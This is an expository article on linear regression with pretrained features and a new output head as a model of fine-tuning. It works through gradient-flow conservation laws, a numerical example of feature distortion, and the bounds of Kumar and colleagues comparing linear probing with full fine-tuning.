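# Linear Regression with Pretrained Features and a New Output Layer as a Model of Fine-Tuning

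## Pretrained features, a new head and the linear model

Fine-tuning takes a neural network that has learned one task and trains it further on another. The first stage, pretraining, uses a large, general dataset, such as millions of photographs or a large share of the text on the web. The second stage uses data for the target task, which is usually much scarcer. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, call this two-stage pipeline an essential workhorse of modern deep learning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues note in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that pretraining on unlabelled pictures raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 94% to 98% on CIFAR-10, a test of small photographs in ten categories.

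All the layers of a network except the last turn the input into a list of numbers, the features. The last layer, the head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give a prediction. The features may be useful for many tasks, but the head is specific to the original one. For example, a network that sorts pictures into a thousand categories has a thousand outputs, but sorting them into five categories requires a head with five. So people usually replace the head with a new one. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows this with BERT, a language model, and a set of Yelp reviews with five possible labels. The software replaces BERT's pretrained head with a randomly initialised one.

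At that moment the model consists of good features and a head full of noise. There are three common ways to go on:

- **Head-only training** freezes the features and fits the new head to the data. Researchers call it linear probing, or LP. It amounts to passing the inputs through the frozen layers and then solving an ordinary linear regression, as *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) points out.
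- **Joint training** updates the head and the features together from the start. Researchers call it full fine-tuning, or FT.
- **Head-first training** fits the head alone and then trains everything. Researchers call it LP-FT. The fast.ai programming library does this by default: a reply to Lobvh, a user of its forum, explains that the library's fine-tuning command trains the new layer by itself for one pass through the data before it trains the whole network.

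Training only the new head preserves the pretrained features, but it can't learn a task that needs new ones. Joint training can learn new features but can also damage the pretrained ones, a trade-off that Boursier and Flammarion (2026) describe in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*.

To compare the methods, one has to specify the data on which the finished model will be used. In-distribution error is the average error on new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples, and out-of-distribution error is the average error on examples drawn in some other way. The two can differ widely. Kumar and colleagues report that a pretrained ResNet-50, after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, correctly classifies 98% of new CIFAR-10 images but only 82% of images from STL, a different collection with nearly the same categories.

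Low training error does not settle either of these. Modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have so many adjustable weights that many different settings fit the training data exactly. Joint training from pretrained weights and training from scratch minimise the same training loss, as Kumar and colleagues observe, and differ only in where they start. Yet the resulting models perform very differently on new data. Any explanation therefore has to consider the starting point and the path training follows from it.

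### One layer: the nearest exact fit

Plain linear regression already shows how the starting weights can matter. Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a single training example with input (1, 2) and correct output 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit the example perfectly, since any pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 does. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, ends at (0.2, 0.4) if it starts from (0, 0) and at (0.6, 0.2) if it starts from (1, 1). On the input (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the training input, the first model predicts 0 and the second predicts 1, the same as before training.

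The general case works the same way. The model predicts wᵀx, where x is an input with d numbers and w is a vector of d weights. The rows of the matrix X are the n training inputs, and the vector y holds the correct outputs. The loss is the sum of squared errors, L(w) = ‖Xw − y‖². The training span, S, is the set of all sums of multiples of the training inputs, and m is its dimension. A direction is off-span if it is perpendicular to everything in S. Off-span directions exist when m is smaller than d, and moving w along one changes no training prediction.

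Two lines of algebra show where gradient descent ends up, starting from a vector w₀:

1. The gradient is 2Xᵀ(Xw − y), a combination of the rows of X, so every step lies in S and the total movement w∞ − w₀ lies in S too.
2. If w∞ fits the data exactly and w is any other exact fit, then X(w − w∞) = 0, so w − w∞ is perpendicular to S, and Pythagoras gives ‖w − w₀‖² = ‖w − w∞‖² + ‖w∞ − w₀‖².

The first line means that gradient descent never changes the part of w₀ orthogonal to the span of the training features. The second means that w∞, where gradient descent ends, is the exact fit closest to w₀.

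Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, show that the argument still holds when each step uses only a small random batch of examples, and that step size doesn't affect the end point as long as training reaches an exact fit. For steps based on one example at a time, *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) shows that a step size of at most 1/‖x‖² for every training input x is sufficient to reach an exact fit. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) shows that gradient descent takes a nearly direct path, so the weights travel a short distance as well as ending close to where they started.

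The nearest-fit result holds for the squared loss and other losses that reach their minimum at finite weights. The logistic loss, which is common in classification, has no such minimum, so the weights grow without limit. Gunasekar and colleagues recall an earlier result that the direction of the weights then approaches that of the separator with the widest margin between the classes.

With a random start, the off-span part of the final weights is left-over noise. With a pretrained start it is whatever pretraining put there. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, read the old result in just this way, as a result about fine-tuning. Suppose that w₀ solves the old task perfectly, that w⋆ solves the new one, and that the new labels contain no errors. Then the final weights are

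w∞ = (the part of w⋆ in S) + (the off-span part of w₀).

The test error depends only on the part of w⋆ − w₀ outside the span of the training inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs, Shachaf and colleagues bound the error by roughly (d − n)/d times the squared distance between the two tasks. With d = 10,000 weights and n = 5,000 examples, at most about half of the initial error remains.

Test error depends on the directions in which the tasks differ as well as the distance between them. Shachaf and colleagues simulated pairs of equally distant tasks with 1,000 input dimensions, 50 of which varied much more than the others. When the old and new tasks differed only in these 50 strong directions, a modest number of examples was enough to learn the difference, and test error fell to zero well before 1,000 examples. When the tasks differed only in the weak directions, the model did better than in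 the first case with very few examples, but worse with more.

Fine-tuning a one-layer model does not change its prediction for an input that is entirely off-span. This no longer holds when the model has a separate head.

### Two layers: a feature map and a head

To represent a pretrained network with a new head, split the weight vector in two by setting w = Bᵀv. The prediction becomes

f(x) = vᵀBx.

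The matrix B is the feature map, the stand-in for all the pretrained layers. It turns an input of d numbers into k features. The vector v is the new head, with one weight per feature. Kumar and colleagues give rough sizes for the problem they have in mind:

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| d | numbers in each input | 10,000 |
| k | features | 100 |
| m | dimension of the training span S | 5,000 |
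| n | training examples | at least m |

Their analysis requires m to be smaller than d − k, which leaves more than k off-span directions. They also assume that the out-of-distribution data covers every direction of the input space, so some of it must have an off-span part.

These sizes make head-only training and joint training quite different problems. Head-only training has 100 adjustable numbers and 5,000 independent equations to satisfy, so it is not overparameterised. Outside degenerate cases there is a single best head, and it fits the data exactly only if the training labels happen to be a linear combination of the pretrained features. Joint training has a little over a million adjustable numbers (the 100 × 10,000 entries of B and the 100 of v) for the same 5,000 equations, so it can fit the data in infinitely many ways.

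The loss is again the sum of squared errors, L(v, B) = ‖XBᵀv − y‖². Theorists usually study it under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The weights then move smoothly according to

dv/dt = −∂L/∂v and dB/dt = −∂L/∂B,

starting from the pretrained feature map B₀ and a head v₀ that is random or zero. For head-only training the second equation becomes dB/dt = 0. Gradient flow removes the step size from the problem and allows the use of calculus, at the price of ignoring whatever large steps do in practice.

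The function f is still linear in x. The product of B and v is an ordinary weight vector, so the two-layer model can't represent anything that the one-layer model couldn't. But the loss is no longer convex in the trained parameters, v and B. On a convex loss, the midpoint between two settings is never worse than both of them. The settings (v, B) and (−v, −B) give the same predictions because the minus signs cancel, so if one fits the data perfectly, the other does too. Their midpoint is v = 0 and B = 0, which predicts zero for every input and so has a higher loss unless every target is zero.

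According to *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), the points where gradient descent on a two-layer linear network can stall short of the best fit are unstable saddle points rather than bad local minima. Joint training is hard to analyse mainly because the two layers interact. B changes at a rate that depends on the current v, and vice versa. The one-layer proof breaks down because w = Bᵀv no longer moves only within S. Every input shares the same head, so fitting the head to the training examples also changes predictions for off-span inputs.

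### Where the model came from

*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of linear networks as a simplified model of deep learning back to work by Baldi and Hornik in 1989 and Fukumizu in 1998. Saxe and colleagues made the model popular by solving its training exactly for certain starting weights, and their solutions closely matched simulations from small random starts. Although the network computes a linear function, its learning curves show long plateaus followed by sudden improvement, much like those of non-linear networks. Saxe and colleagues also found that a certain combination of the two layers' weights stays constant throughout training.

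A small random initialization is a poor model of fine-tuning, which starts from weights that already contain a lot of learned information. In 2021, Shachaf and colleagues studied deep linear networks initialized with pretrained weights, but they kept the whole network, including the output layer. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues combined a pretrained B₀ with a new head and proved that training the two jointly can perform badly out of distribution even when the features are good. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) still describes much of the theory as concerned with small, uninformative initializations.

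There are several kinds of evidence on how far the linear model describes real fine-tuning, and they differ a good deal in what they can establish. Exact calculations settle what happens in cases small enough to solve by hand. Theorems cover models of any size, provided their assumptions hold. Theory for non-linear networks drops the assumption of linearity but usually adds others. Some of it covers the kernel (or lazy) regime, in which the features hardly change during training, and some covers the feature-learning (or rich) regime, in which they change substantially. Controlled experiments, mostly on image classifiers, compare the training methods on real data with known shifts between training and test. The last kind of evidence comes from large language models and robot controllers in actual use, where a new head is often combined with other changes, so it is harder to tell which one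 made the difference.

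## How the head and the features move together

The equations for joint training of the head and the feature map are short enough to work through by hand.

### The two gradients

Let r = XBᵀv − y be the list of current errors on the n training examples. Let g = Xᵀr be the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its error. Differentiating the loss gives

∂L/∂v = 2Bg and ∂L/∂B = 2vgᵀ,

so under gradient flow

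dv/dt = −2Bg and dB/dt = −2vgᵀ.

The vector g lies in the training span S, and in the one-layer model the weights moved along −g. Here the head moves along −Bg, where Bg is g passed through the features. Each feature (a row of B) moves along g at a speed proportional to its head weight. If the head starts at zero, the features don't move at first and speed up only as the head grows.

For an off-span input u, gᵀu = 0 throughout training, so the change in Bu is −2v(gᵀu) = 0. The features of u therefore keep their pretrained values, and the prediction vᵀBu changes only because the head v changes.

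Training changes the in-span features but not the off-span ones, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion. This matters because training fits the shared head to the changed in-span features, but the model also applies that head to the unchanged off-span features.

### What stays constant

The two layers are also tied together by a conservation law. The product rule gives

d(vvᵀ)/dt = −2(Bgvᵀ + vgᵀBᵀ)

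d(BBᵀ)/dt = −2(vgᵀBᵀ + Bgvᵀ)

and the right-hand sides are the same. So the k-by-k matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ keeps its starting value for the whole of training. The data and the labels enter only through g, which cancels. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove this for any differentiable loss and for any two neighbouring layers with no non-linearity between them. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) lists one such matrix for every pair of adjacent layers in a deep linear network.

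Each diagonal entry of the matrix is the squared head weight of one feature minus the squared length of that feature's row in B. The other entries do the same for pairs of features. Suppose the pretrained features start out perpendicular to each other with length 1, as Kumar and colleagues assume, and the head starts at zero. Then at every later moment

BBᵀ = I + vvᵀ.

If the head grows from zero to length 2, the sum of the squared entries of B must increase by 4. B can't change outside the span S, so all of that increase happens inside S. A head that has to move far therefore also changes the features, but only their in-span part.

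With different learning rates, η_v for the head and η_B for the features, the same calculation shows that vvᵀ/η_v − BBᵀ/η_B stays constant. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) uses this version of the law. If the head's learning rate is ten times that of the features, a given change in vvᵀ changes BBᵀ by only a tenth as much as it would with equal rates.

There are no further laws of this kind to find. According to *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023), the balance laws already known for linear and ReLU networks are the only independent quantities that gradient flow conserves whatever the dataset. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.)

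### A worked example

The smallest case in which distortion can occur has two-dimensional inputs and a single feature. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this case with a picture, and a numerical example follows.

The pretrained feature is b = (0.8, 0.6) and the correct weights are 0.75b = (0.6, 0.45). The pretraining was therefore perfect, and the model needs only a head with the value 0.75. There is one training example, x = (1, 0) with y = 0.6. The direction (0, 1) is outside the span of the training data, and the correct output there is 0.45.

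Head-only training solves 0.8v = 0.6, which gives v = 0.75. The model's weights are then 0.75b, so it is right for every input.

Joint training starts from v = 0. The second entry of b never changes, so b₂ = 0.6 throughout. For the other two numbers the equations are

dv/dt = −2(vb₁ − 0.6)b₁ and db₁/dt = −2(vb₁ − 0.6)v.

At the start, v grows at a rate of 0.96 while b₁ stands still. After that both grow, and v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. Training stops when vb₁ = 0.6. Substituting b₁ = 0.6/v into the conservation law gives

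v⁴ + 0.64v² − 0.36 = 0,

whose positive solution is v² = 0.36. So v = 0.6 and b₁ = 1. The path there looks like this:

| v | b₁ | Prediction at (1, 0), correct value 0.6 | Prediction at (0, 1), correct value 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.825 | 0.165 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.894 | 0.358 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.472 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.36 |

The final model fits the training example perfectly but predicts 0.36 instead of 0.45 at (0, 1), which is 20% too low. Training changed the feature from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0.6). The entries of the pretrained feature had the same 4 to 3 ratio as the correct weights, and no head can restore that ratio once b₁ has changed. Because b₁ grew, a smaller head was enough to fit the training example, but that head is too small for the second coordinate, where the feature didn't grow.

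### Changing one thing at a time

The same algebra covers many variations. If the head learns ρ times as fast as the feature, v²/ρ − b₁² keeps its starting value c, and training ends at

v² = (ρ/2)(c + √(c² + 4y²/ρ)).

In every row of the next table the pretrained feature points in exactly the right direction, so head-only training would give the correct answer.

| Change to the example | Final v | Final b₁ | Prediction at (0, 1) | Correct value |
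|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.360 | 0.45 |
| True weights are 0.1b | 0.099 | 0.806 | 0.0595 | 0.06 |
| True weights are 3b | 1.450 | 1.656 | 0.870 | 1.80 |
| Head learns 10 times faster | 0.721 | 0.832 | 0.433 | 0.45 |
| Feature learns 10 times faster | 0.401 | 1.498 | 0.240 | 0.45 |
| Head starts at 3 | 2.899 | 0.207 | 1.74 | 0.45 |
| Head starts at −1 | −0.898 | −0.668 | −0.54 | 0.45 |
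| Feature is (8, 6), same true weights | 0.075 | 8.000 | 0.450 | 0.45 |

The second and third rows show the effect of moving the head a short or long distance. When the head needs to reach only 0.1, the feature barely changes and the error is under 1%. When it needs to reach 3, the feature doubles along the training direction, the head stops at less than half that value, and the off-span prediction is 52% too low.

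If the head learns faster than the feature, it does most of the fitting before the feature has moved much. When the head learns ten times faster, the error at (0, 1) shrinks from 0.09 to about 0.017. As the ratio of the head's speed to the feature's grows without limit, the head is always at its best fit for the current features. Boursier and Flammarion call this two-timescale training. In this example the limit is the same as head-only training, because one head weight is enough to fit one training point. If the feature learns faster than the head, it does more of the fitting and the error grows.

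The large head gives the worst error in the table. With a head of 3, the model predicts 2.4 at (1, 0), where it should predict 0.6. Training corrects this mostly by shrinking the feature, not by shrinking the head to 0.75. Each one's speed is proportional to the size of the other, so the smaller one moves faster. The head goes from 3 to 2.9 while b₁ falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The prediction at (0, 1) therefore stays near its starting value of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

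A head that starts with the wrong sign can do a different kind of damage. When v starts at −1, the conserved quantity is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so v² can never fall below 0.36 and v stays negative. The model can then fit a positive label only if b₁ turns negative, which it does. The second entry of b keeps its old sign, so the trained model fits perfectly at (1, 0) but predicts the wrong sign at (0, 1).

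All this can be read off one equation. The combined weights w = Bᵀv move according to

dw/dt = −2(η_B‖v‖²g + η_v BᵀBg).

The first term matches the one-layer model and does not change off-span predictions. The second term is head-only training, which moves w along the features, so what the model learns on the training data also affects its predictions on off-span inputs. Joint training mixes the two in proportions that depend on the relative sizes of the head and the features. In the original example, the head and the feature are similar in size, so neither term dominates.

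Kunin and colleagues analyze a model with one feature at both extremes of imbalance between the head and the feature. When the head is much larger than the feature, the model follows the path of ordinary linear regression. When the head is much smaller, the weights first move along the direction of the existing feature. If that direction can't fit the data, the feature later turns slowly, and a larger imbalance makes this turn start later. They also prove that in the under-determined case, training ends at a compromise between small weights and keeping the starting direction, and that a relatively small head shifts the compromise towards keeping the direction.

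This is why the last row of the table is so good. Multiplying the pretrained feature by ten does not change what it represents, but the head now has to reach only 0.075, and the distortion nearly disappears. The scale of the pretrained features largely determines how much joint training harms them, although it has no effect here on the final predictions of head-only training. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) relies on a similar effect when it argues that theory for frozen features should roughly describe full fine-tuning from a small new head, as long as the features learn little. It adds that full fine-tuning can in general rotate the features and change the directions they cover.

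### When the pretrained features are wrong

If the true weights are instead (0.6, 0.30), no multiple of b = (0.8, 0.6) is correct. The training example (1, 0) still has the label 0.6, so both methods reach the same solutions as before. At (0, 1), head-only training predicts 0.45 and joint training predicts 0.36. The correct value is 0.30, so joint training now has the smaller error, 0.06 against 0.15.

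Joint training learned nothing about the direction (0, 1), because the data contained no information about it. In this example, joint training gives a smaller weight in that direction than the pretrained feature implies, and the feature happened to overstate the true weight. If the true weights were (0.6, 0.60) instead, the feature would understate it, and head-only training would have the smaller error, 0.15 compared with 0.24 for joint training. The example shows that the case against joint training depends on the pretrained features being good. With poor features, there is no general reason to prefer the prediction they imply.

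The example is also too small to show the usual advantage of joint training, a better fit to in-distribution data. With one training direction and one feature, the head alone already fits that data exactly.

### Stopping early

Stopping joint training before the features have moved too far doesn't help in the original example. The prediction at (0, 1) is always 0.6v, and v rises steadily from 0 to 0.6, so the prediction climbs from 0 to 0.36 and is closest to 0.45 at the end. The training prediction also improves throughout. Stopping at v = 0.4, for instance, gives 0.24 at (0, 1) and 0.358 at (1, 0), both worse than the final values.

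The features and the head change at the same time, so the head never reaches its target while the features are still intact. Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that holds at every point during joint training, for any number of features.

When the features are wrong, stopping early can help a little. If the truth is (0.6, 0.30), the prediction at (0, 1) passes through the correct value at v = 0.5, when the training prediction is only 0.472. The sum of the squared errors in the two directions is lowest just before the end of training, at about 0.0030, compared with 0.0036 for the finished model.

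### How far the calculation carries

Real training takes steps of finite size, which break the conservation law. If h is the step size and r is the current training error, one step of gradient descent in the example multiplies v² − b₁² by exactly 1 − 4h²r². The imbalance between the layers therefore shrinks a little with each step. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) finds that in a model with two weights, this drift is always towards flatter parts of the loss. The drift is small for moderate steps. With h = 0.1, the example ends with a prediction of about 0.364 at (0, 1), compared with 0.360 for gradient flow. Du and colleagues show for a related problem, splitting a matrix into two factors, that the imbalance stays small if the steps shrink fast enough over time.

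Momentum, which adds a running total of past gradients to each step, disturbs the conservation law more. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024), in *Keep the Momentum*, count the conserved quantities in a two-layer linear network whose hidden layer is small enough. With r features, there are r(r + 1)/2 under gradient flow and r(r − 1)/2 with momentum. The worked example has a single feature, so it has one conserved quantity without momentum and none with it, and the formula for the end point no longer holds exactly when momentum is used. The off-span result still holds, because the rows of a sum of past gradients all lie in S. The off-span result can also fail under optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of each weight separately.

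Gradient flow conserves fewer quantities in non-linear networks. Du and colleagues show that with ReLU units between the layers, it still conserves the difference between the squared norms of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, but the rest of the matrix is no longer fixed. Marcotte and colleagues find that with momentum, even those differences are no longer conserved.

In the worked example, joint training gets the off-span direction wrong even though the pretrained feature is perfect, the label has no noise, the training error goes to zero, and the steps are infinitely small. So the harm can occur without poor features, noise, or careless optimisation. In the table, its size ranges from a negligible error to a prediction with the wrong sign, depending on choices whose equivalents in a real network can't be identified by analogy.

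The clean split between features that change and features that don't is also an idealisation. In the example, training moves the feature of (1, 0) by 0.2 and leaves that of (0, 1) unchanged. Kumar and colleagues measured how far features moved in a ResNet-50 they fine-tuned to sort photographs into 17 kinds of animal. On average, the features of in-distribution photographs moved by 0.0188, and those of photographs showing other species or breeds of the same animals moved by 0.0167. The in-distribution features moved more, as the linear model predicts, but only by about 13%.

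## The proof that joint training can spoil good features

In the worked example, joint training spoiled a perfect pretrained feature. Kumar and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the error of joint training (Theorem 3.3 in the preprint, Theorem 3.2 in the published ICLR version).

### The theorem

Suppose the correct output for an input x is v⋆ᵀB⋆x, where B⋆ is an ideal feature map and v⋆ an ideal head. The correct weights are then w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆. The rows of B⋆, like those of the pretrained map B₀, have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Write L_ood for the mean squared error on out-of-distribution data. At every moment of joint training from B₀ and a starting head v₀,

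√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ],

as long as cos θ_max is above zero.

The feature error ε measures how far B₀ is from B⋆. A new head can undo any rotation of the features, so the distance is the smallest value of ‖B₀ − UB⋆‖ over all rotations U, where the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. With a single feature, ε is the distance between two unit vectors. The proof starts by rotating B⋆ and v⋆ together so that B⋆ is as close as possible to B₀, and U is no longer needed after that.

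The head misalignment φ compares the starting head with the ideal one:

φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|.

For a head that starts at zero, φ is ‖v⋆‖², which is the same as ‖w⋆‖².

Let R₀ be the row space of B₀, a k-dimensional subspace of the input space, and let S⊥ be the subspace of off-span directions. The angle θ_max is the largest of the k principal angles between R₀ and S⊥. For a unit vector in R₀, the length of its off-span part is the cosine of its angle with S⊥, and cos θ_max is the smallest such length. The vector that attains this minimum gives the combination of features that responds least to off-span inputs. The cosines of all k angles are the singular values of EᵀF, where the columns of E and F form orthonormal bases of R₀ and S⊥.

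Finally, Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the out-of-distribution inputs. Its smallest eigenvalue, σ_min(Σ), is the smallest mean square of the inputs along any direction.

The theorem requires m < d − k, which the worked example narrowly fails because it has d = 2 and k = m = 1. Adding a third input coordinate that neither the feature nor the correct weights use meets the condition and changes nothing else. The training input is now (1, 0, 0), the feature is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the correct weights are (0.6, 0.45, 0).

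| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| ε | 0, because the feature is perfect |
| ‖w⋆‖ | 0.75 |
| φ | 0.75² = 0.5625 |
| cos θ_max | 0.6, the length of the feature's off-span part |
| k | 1 |
| σ_min(Σ) | 1, if Σ is the identity matrix |

The smaller of φ and φ²/‖w⋆‖ is 0.422, and (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² is 3.06, so the bound is 0.6 × 0.422 / 3.06, or about 0.083. The true error at the end of training is 0.09.

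### The proof

Let w = Bᵀv be the model's current weights and let Δ = ‖w − w⋆‖ be their distance from the correct ones. Expanding the square gives

L_ood = (w − w⋆)ᵀΣ(w − w⋆) ≥ σ_min(Σ)Δ².

This is Lemma A.7, which both versions of the paper print with the inequality backwards, as ≤ instead of ≥. The proof needs a lower bound on the error, so that it is enough to show that Δ can't get close to zero.

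The argument starts from off-span inputs. Their features never change, so the model's prediction for an off-span x is vᵀB₀x. Write c for cos θ_max. Because c is above zero, every direction in the k-dimensional feature space has an off-span input x, of length at most 1, whose features B₀x point in that direction and have length c. Choose the x whose features point along v − v⋆. Then

c‖v − v⋆‖ = (v − v⋆)ᵀB₀x = (w − B₀ᵀv⋆)ᵀx ≤ Δ + ε‖w⋆‖.

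So a model with a small error and good features must have a head close to v⋆.

The conserved matrix now links the head to the features. Multiplying the conservation law by v⋆ᵀ on the left and v⋆ on the right gives

(vᵀv⋆)² − ‖Bᵀv⋆‖² = (v₀ᵀv⋆)² − ‖B₀ᵀv⋆‖².

Suppose the head arrives exactly at v⋆. By this equation, the squared length of Bᵀv⋆ then differs from its starting value by φ². But the model's weights are now Bᵀv⋆, and in a correct model they equal w⋆, which has the same length as B₀ᵀv⋆. So the model can't be correct unless φ is zero. The off-span part of B can't move, so the unwanted change in Bᵀv⋆ lies in the training span.

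In the example, if the head reached 0.75, b₁ would be 1.097 and the prediction for the training input would be 0.82 instead of the correct 0.6. Training stops at v = 0.6, which leaves the off-span error of 0.09.

The rest of the proof replaces the exact equalities with approximate ones and adds up the errors. To do this, Kumar and colleagues bound how much B can stretch the vector v − v⋆, using the sum of the squared entries of B. That sum is k + ‖v‖² − ‖v₀‖², which gives the √k in the theorem. The paper prints ‖v⋆‖² instead of ‖v‖² here, a harmless slip because v is already known to be close to v⋆.

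Neither half of the argument mentions the labels or the moment at which training stops.

### How tight the bound is

The close match between 0.083 and 0.09 is partly luck. The proof drops constant factors, and the printed formula does not restore them. If the pretrained feature and the correct weights are both (0.995, 0.1, 0) and the head starts at zero, the formula gives 0.025, but the error after training on (1, 0, 0) is 0.0215. So the inequality is false as printed. When ‖w⋆‖ is at most 1, multiplying the first term by some fixed constant repairs it. When ‖w⋆‖ exceeds 1, ε must also be replaced by ε‖w⋆‖.

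The formula gives a weak bound for models with many features. With the typical sizes from the first section (d = 10,000, m = 5,000 and k = 100), a randomly oriented training span, correct weights of length 1 and a zero head, cos θ_max is about 0.6 and the bound is 0.6/10 × 1/4 = 0.015. A model that predicts zero for every input has an error of 1 on the same scale.

Much of this weakness comes from the √k, which the proof doesn't need. The conservation law gives BBᵀ = I + vvᵀ − v₀v₀ᵀ, so B never stretches a vector by more than √(1 + ‖v‖²), however many features there are.

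With perfect features and a zero head, there is an even shorter route that loses no constants. In that case BBᵀ = I + vvᵀ, and so

‖w‖² = vᵀBBᵀv = ‖v‖² + ‖v‖⁴.

A perfect model would need v = v⋆, and it would also need ‖w‖ = ‖w⋆‖ = ‖v⋆‖. The equation rules this out, because its right-hand side is larger than ‖v‖² for any non-zero head. If the error is Δ, the head has length at least a = ‖w⋆‖ − Δ/c, and ‖w‖ is at most ‖w⋆‖ + Δ. Therefore

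a√(1 + a²) ≤ ‖w⋆‖ + Δ.

In the worked example, this gives a fully proved lower bound on Δ of 0.050, compared with 0.083 from the printed formula. For the typical sizes, it gives 0.096 instead of 0.015.

### Head-only training wins out of distribution

A lower bound for joint training matters only if some other method can do better. Theorem 3.5 compares it with head-only training. It assumes that the in-distribution data fills an m-dimensional subspace, with m between k and d − k, and that there are at least m training examples. The ideal features must also have some overlap with both the training span and the off-span directions, meaning that the cosine of the largest principal angle is above zero in both cases. Then, as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones,

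L_ood(head-only) / L_ood(joint) → 0 in probability,

even if one stops joint training at its best moment.

The proof bounds the error of head-only training from above and the error of joint training from below. The error of head-only training is at most a constant times ε. The constant grows as the overlap between the features and the training span shrinks, because the training data must determine the right weight for every feature. For joint training, Theorem 3.3 shows that the error stays above a positive level as long as φ isn't close to zero. φ is close to zero only when v₀ᵀv⋆ is close to ‖v⋆‖² or −‖v⋆‖², which rarely happens with a random Gaussian head, because v₀ᵀv⋆ then follows a normal distribution centred on zero and, whatever its variance, is unlikely to fall close to either value.

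The worked example has m = k, so it lies just outside these assumptions, but it shows the same pattern. The next table keeps the feature (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the training label 0.6 and varies the correct value at (0, 1, 0). At that point, head-only training always predicts 0.45 and joint training always predicts 0.36. The errors are measured at the end of training, with Σ equal to the identity.

| Correct value at (0, 1, 0) | ε | Head-only error | Joint error | Printed lower bound for joint training |
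|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.140 | 0.039 |
| 0.46 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.074 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.405 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| 0.36 | 0.103 | 0.090 | 0 | −0.032 |
| 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.060 | −0.115 |

Near the third row the head-only error shrinks in proportion to ε, while the joint error stays around 0.09. Further down, the gap closes, and then joint training has the lower error.

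Theorem 3.5 describes a limit and doesn't specify how good the features must be. For Gaussian training data, Kumar and colleagues also derive an explicit threshold. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, head-only training wins if ε is below a constant times

cos θ_max(R⋆, S⊥) · cos² θ_max(R⋆, S) · δ² / (√k · log(n/δ)),

where R⋆ is the space that the rows of B⋆ span. For the typical sizes, with 25,000 examples and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.00002 times the unspecified constant. The guarantee therefore covers only features that are almost exactly right. The true crossover may lie much higher, as it does in the table, where head-only training still ties at ε = 0.05.

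### Joint training wins in distribution

Proposition 3.6 covers imperfect features, meaning that no head on the pretrained features gives the correct weights w⋆. It keeps the same assumptions about the in-distribution data and also assumes that the training span is in general position relative to the features and w⋆. If joint training converges to a local minimum of the loss, then with probability 1 it has a lower in-distribution error than head-only training.

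Kumar and colleagues' proof relies on a 2018 result by Laurent and von Brecht that two-layer linear networks have no bad local minima. The ideal features and head fit the training data exactly, so the minimum training loss is zero and joint training reaches it. A linear model that is correct on m linearly independent examples is correct on everything they span, so the in-distribution error is also zero. Head-only training with imperfect features can't fit the data exactly, so some error remains.

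The smallest example that shows both sides of the trade-off has four input coordinates, one feature and two training inputs. The feature is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64, 0), the correct weights are (0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0), and the training inputs are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), both with label 0.6. Head-only training gives v = 1.098 and predicts 0.659 and 0.527 on the training inputs, while joint training predicts 0.6 on both. At (0, 0, 1, 0), where the correct value is 0.7, head-only training predicts 0.702 and joint training predicts 0.497. With Σ the identity, the out-of-distribution error is 0.094 for head-only training and 0.203 for joint training. For standard Gaussian inputs in the training span, the in-distribution error is 0.094 for head-only training and zero for joint training.

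### How much depends on each premise

**Near-perfect features.** In the worked example the bound is positive only when ε is below 0.083, which requires the pretrained feature to point within 5 degrees of the correct direction. Otherwise the bound is negative and gives no information. One would expect worse features to make the error larger, and Kumar and colleagues remark that they would have liked +ε in the formula. But ε has a negative sign because the pretrained error and the error that joint training adds can cancel, as they do completely in the fifth row of the table.

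Kumar and colleagues call such cancellation very unlikely. That is plausible for large models, because two unrelated errors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular and can't offset each other much. But pretraining errors may not be random, and partial cancellation is common when there are few off-span directions. In the table, the errors partly cancel whenever the feature overstates the off-span weight.

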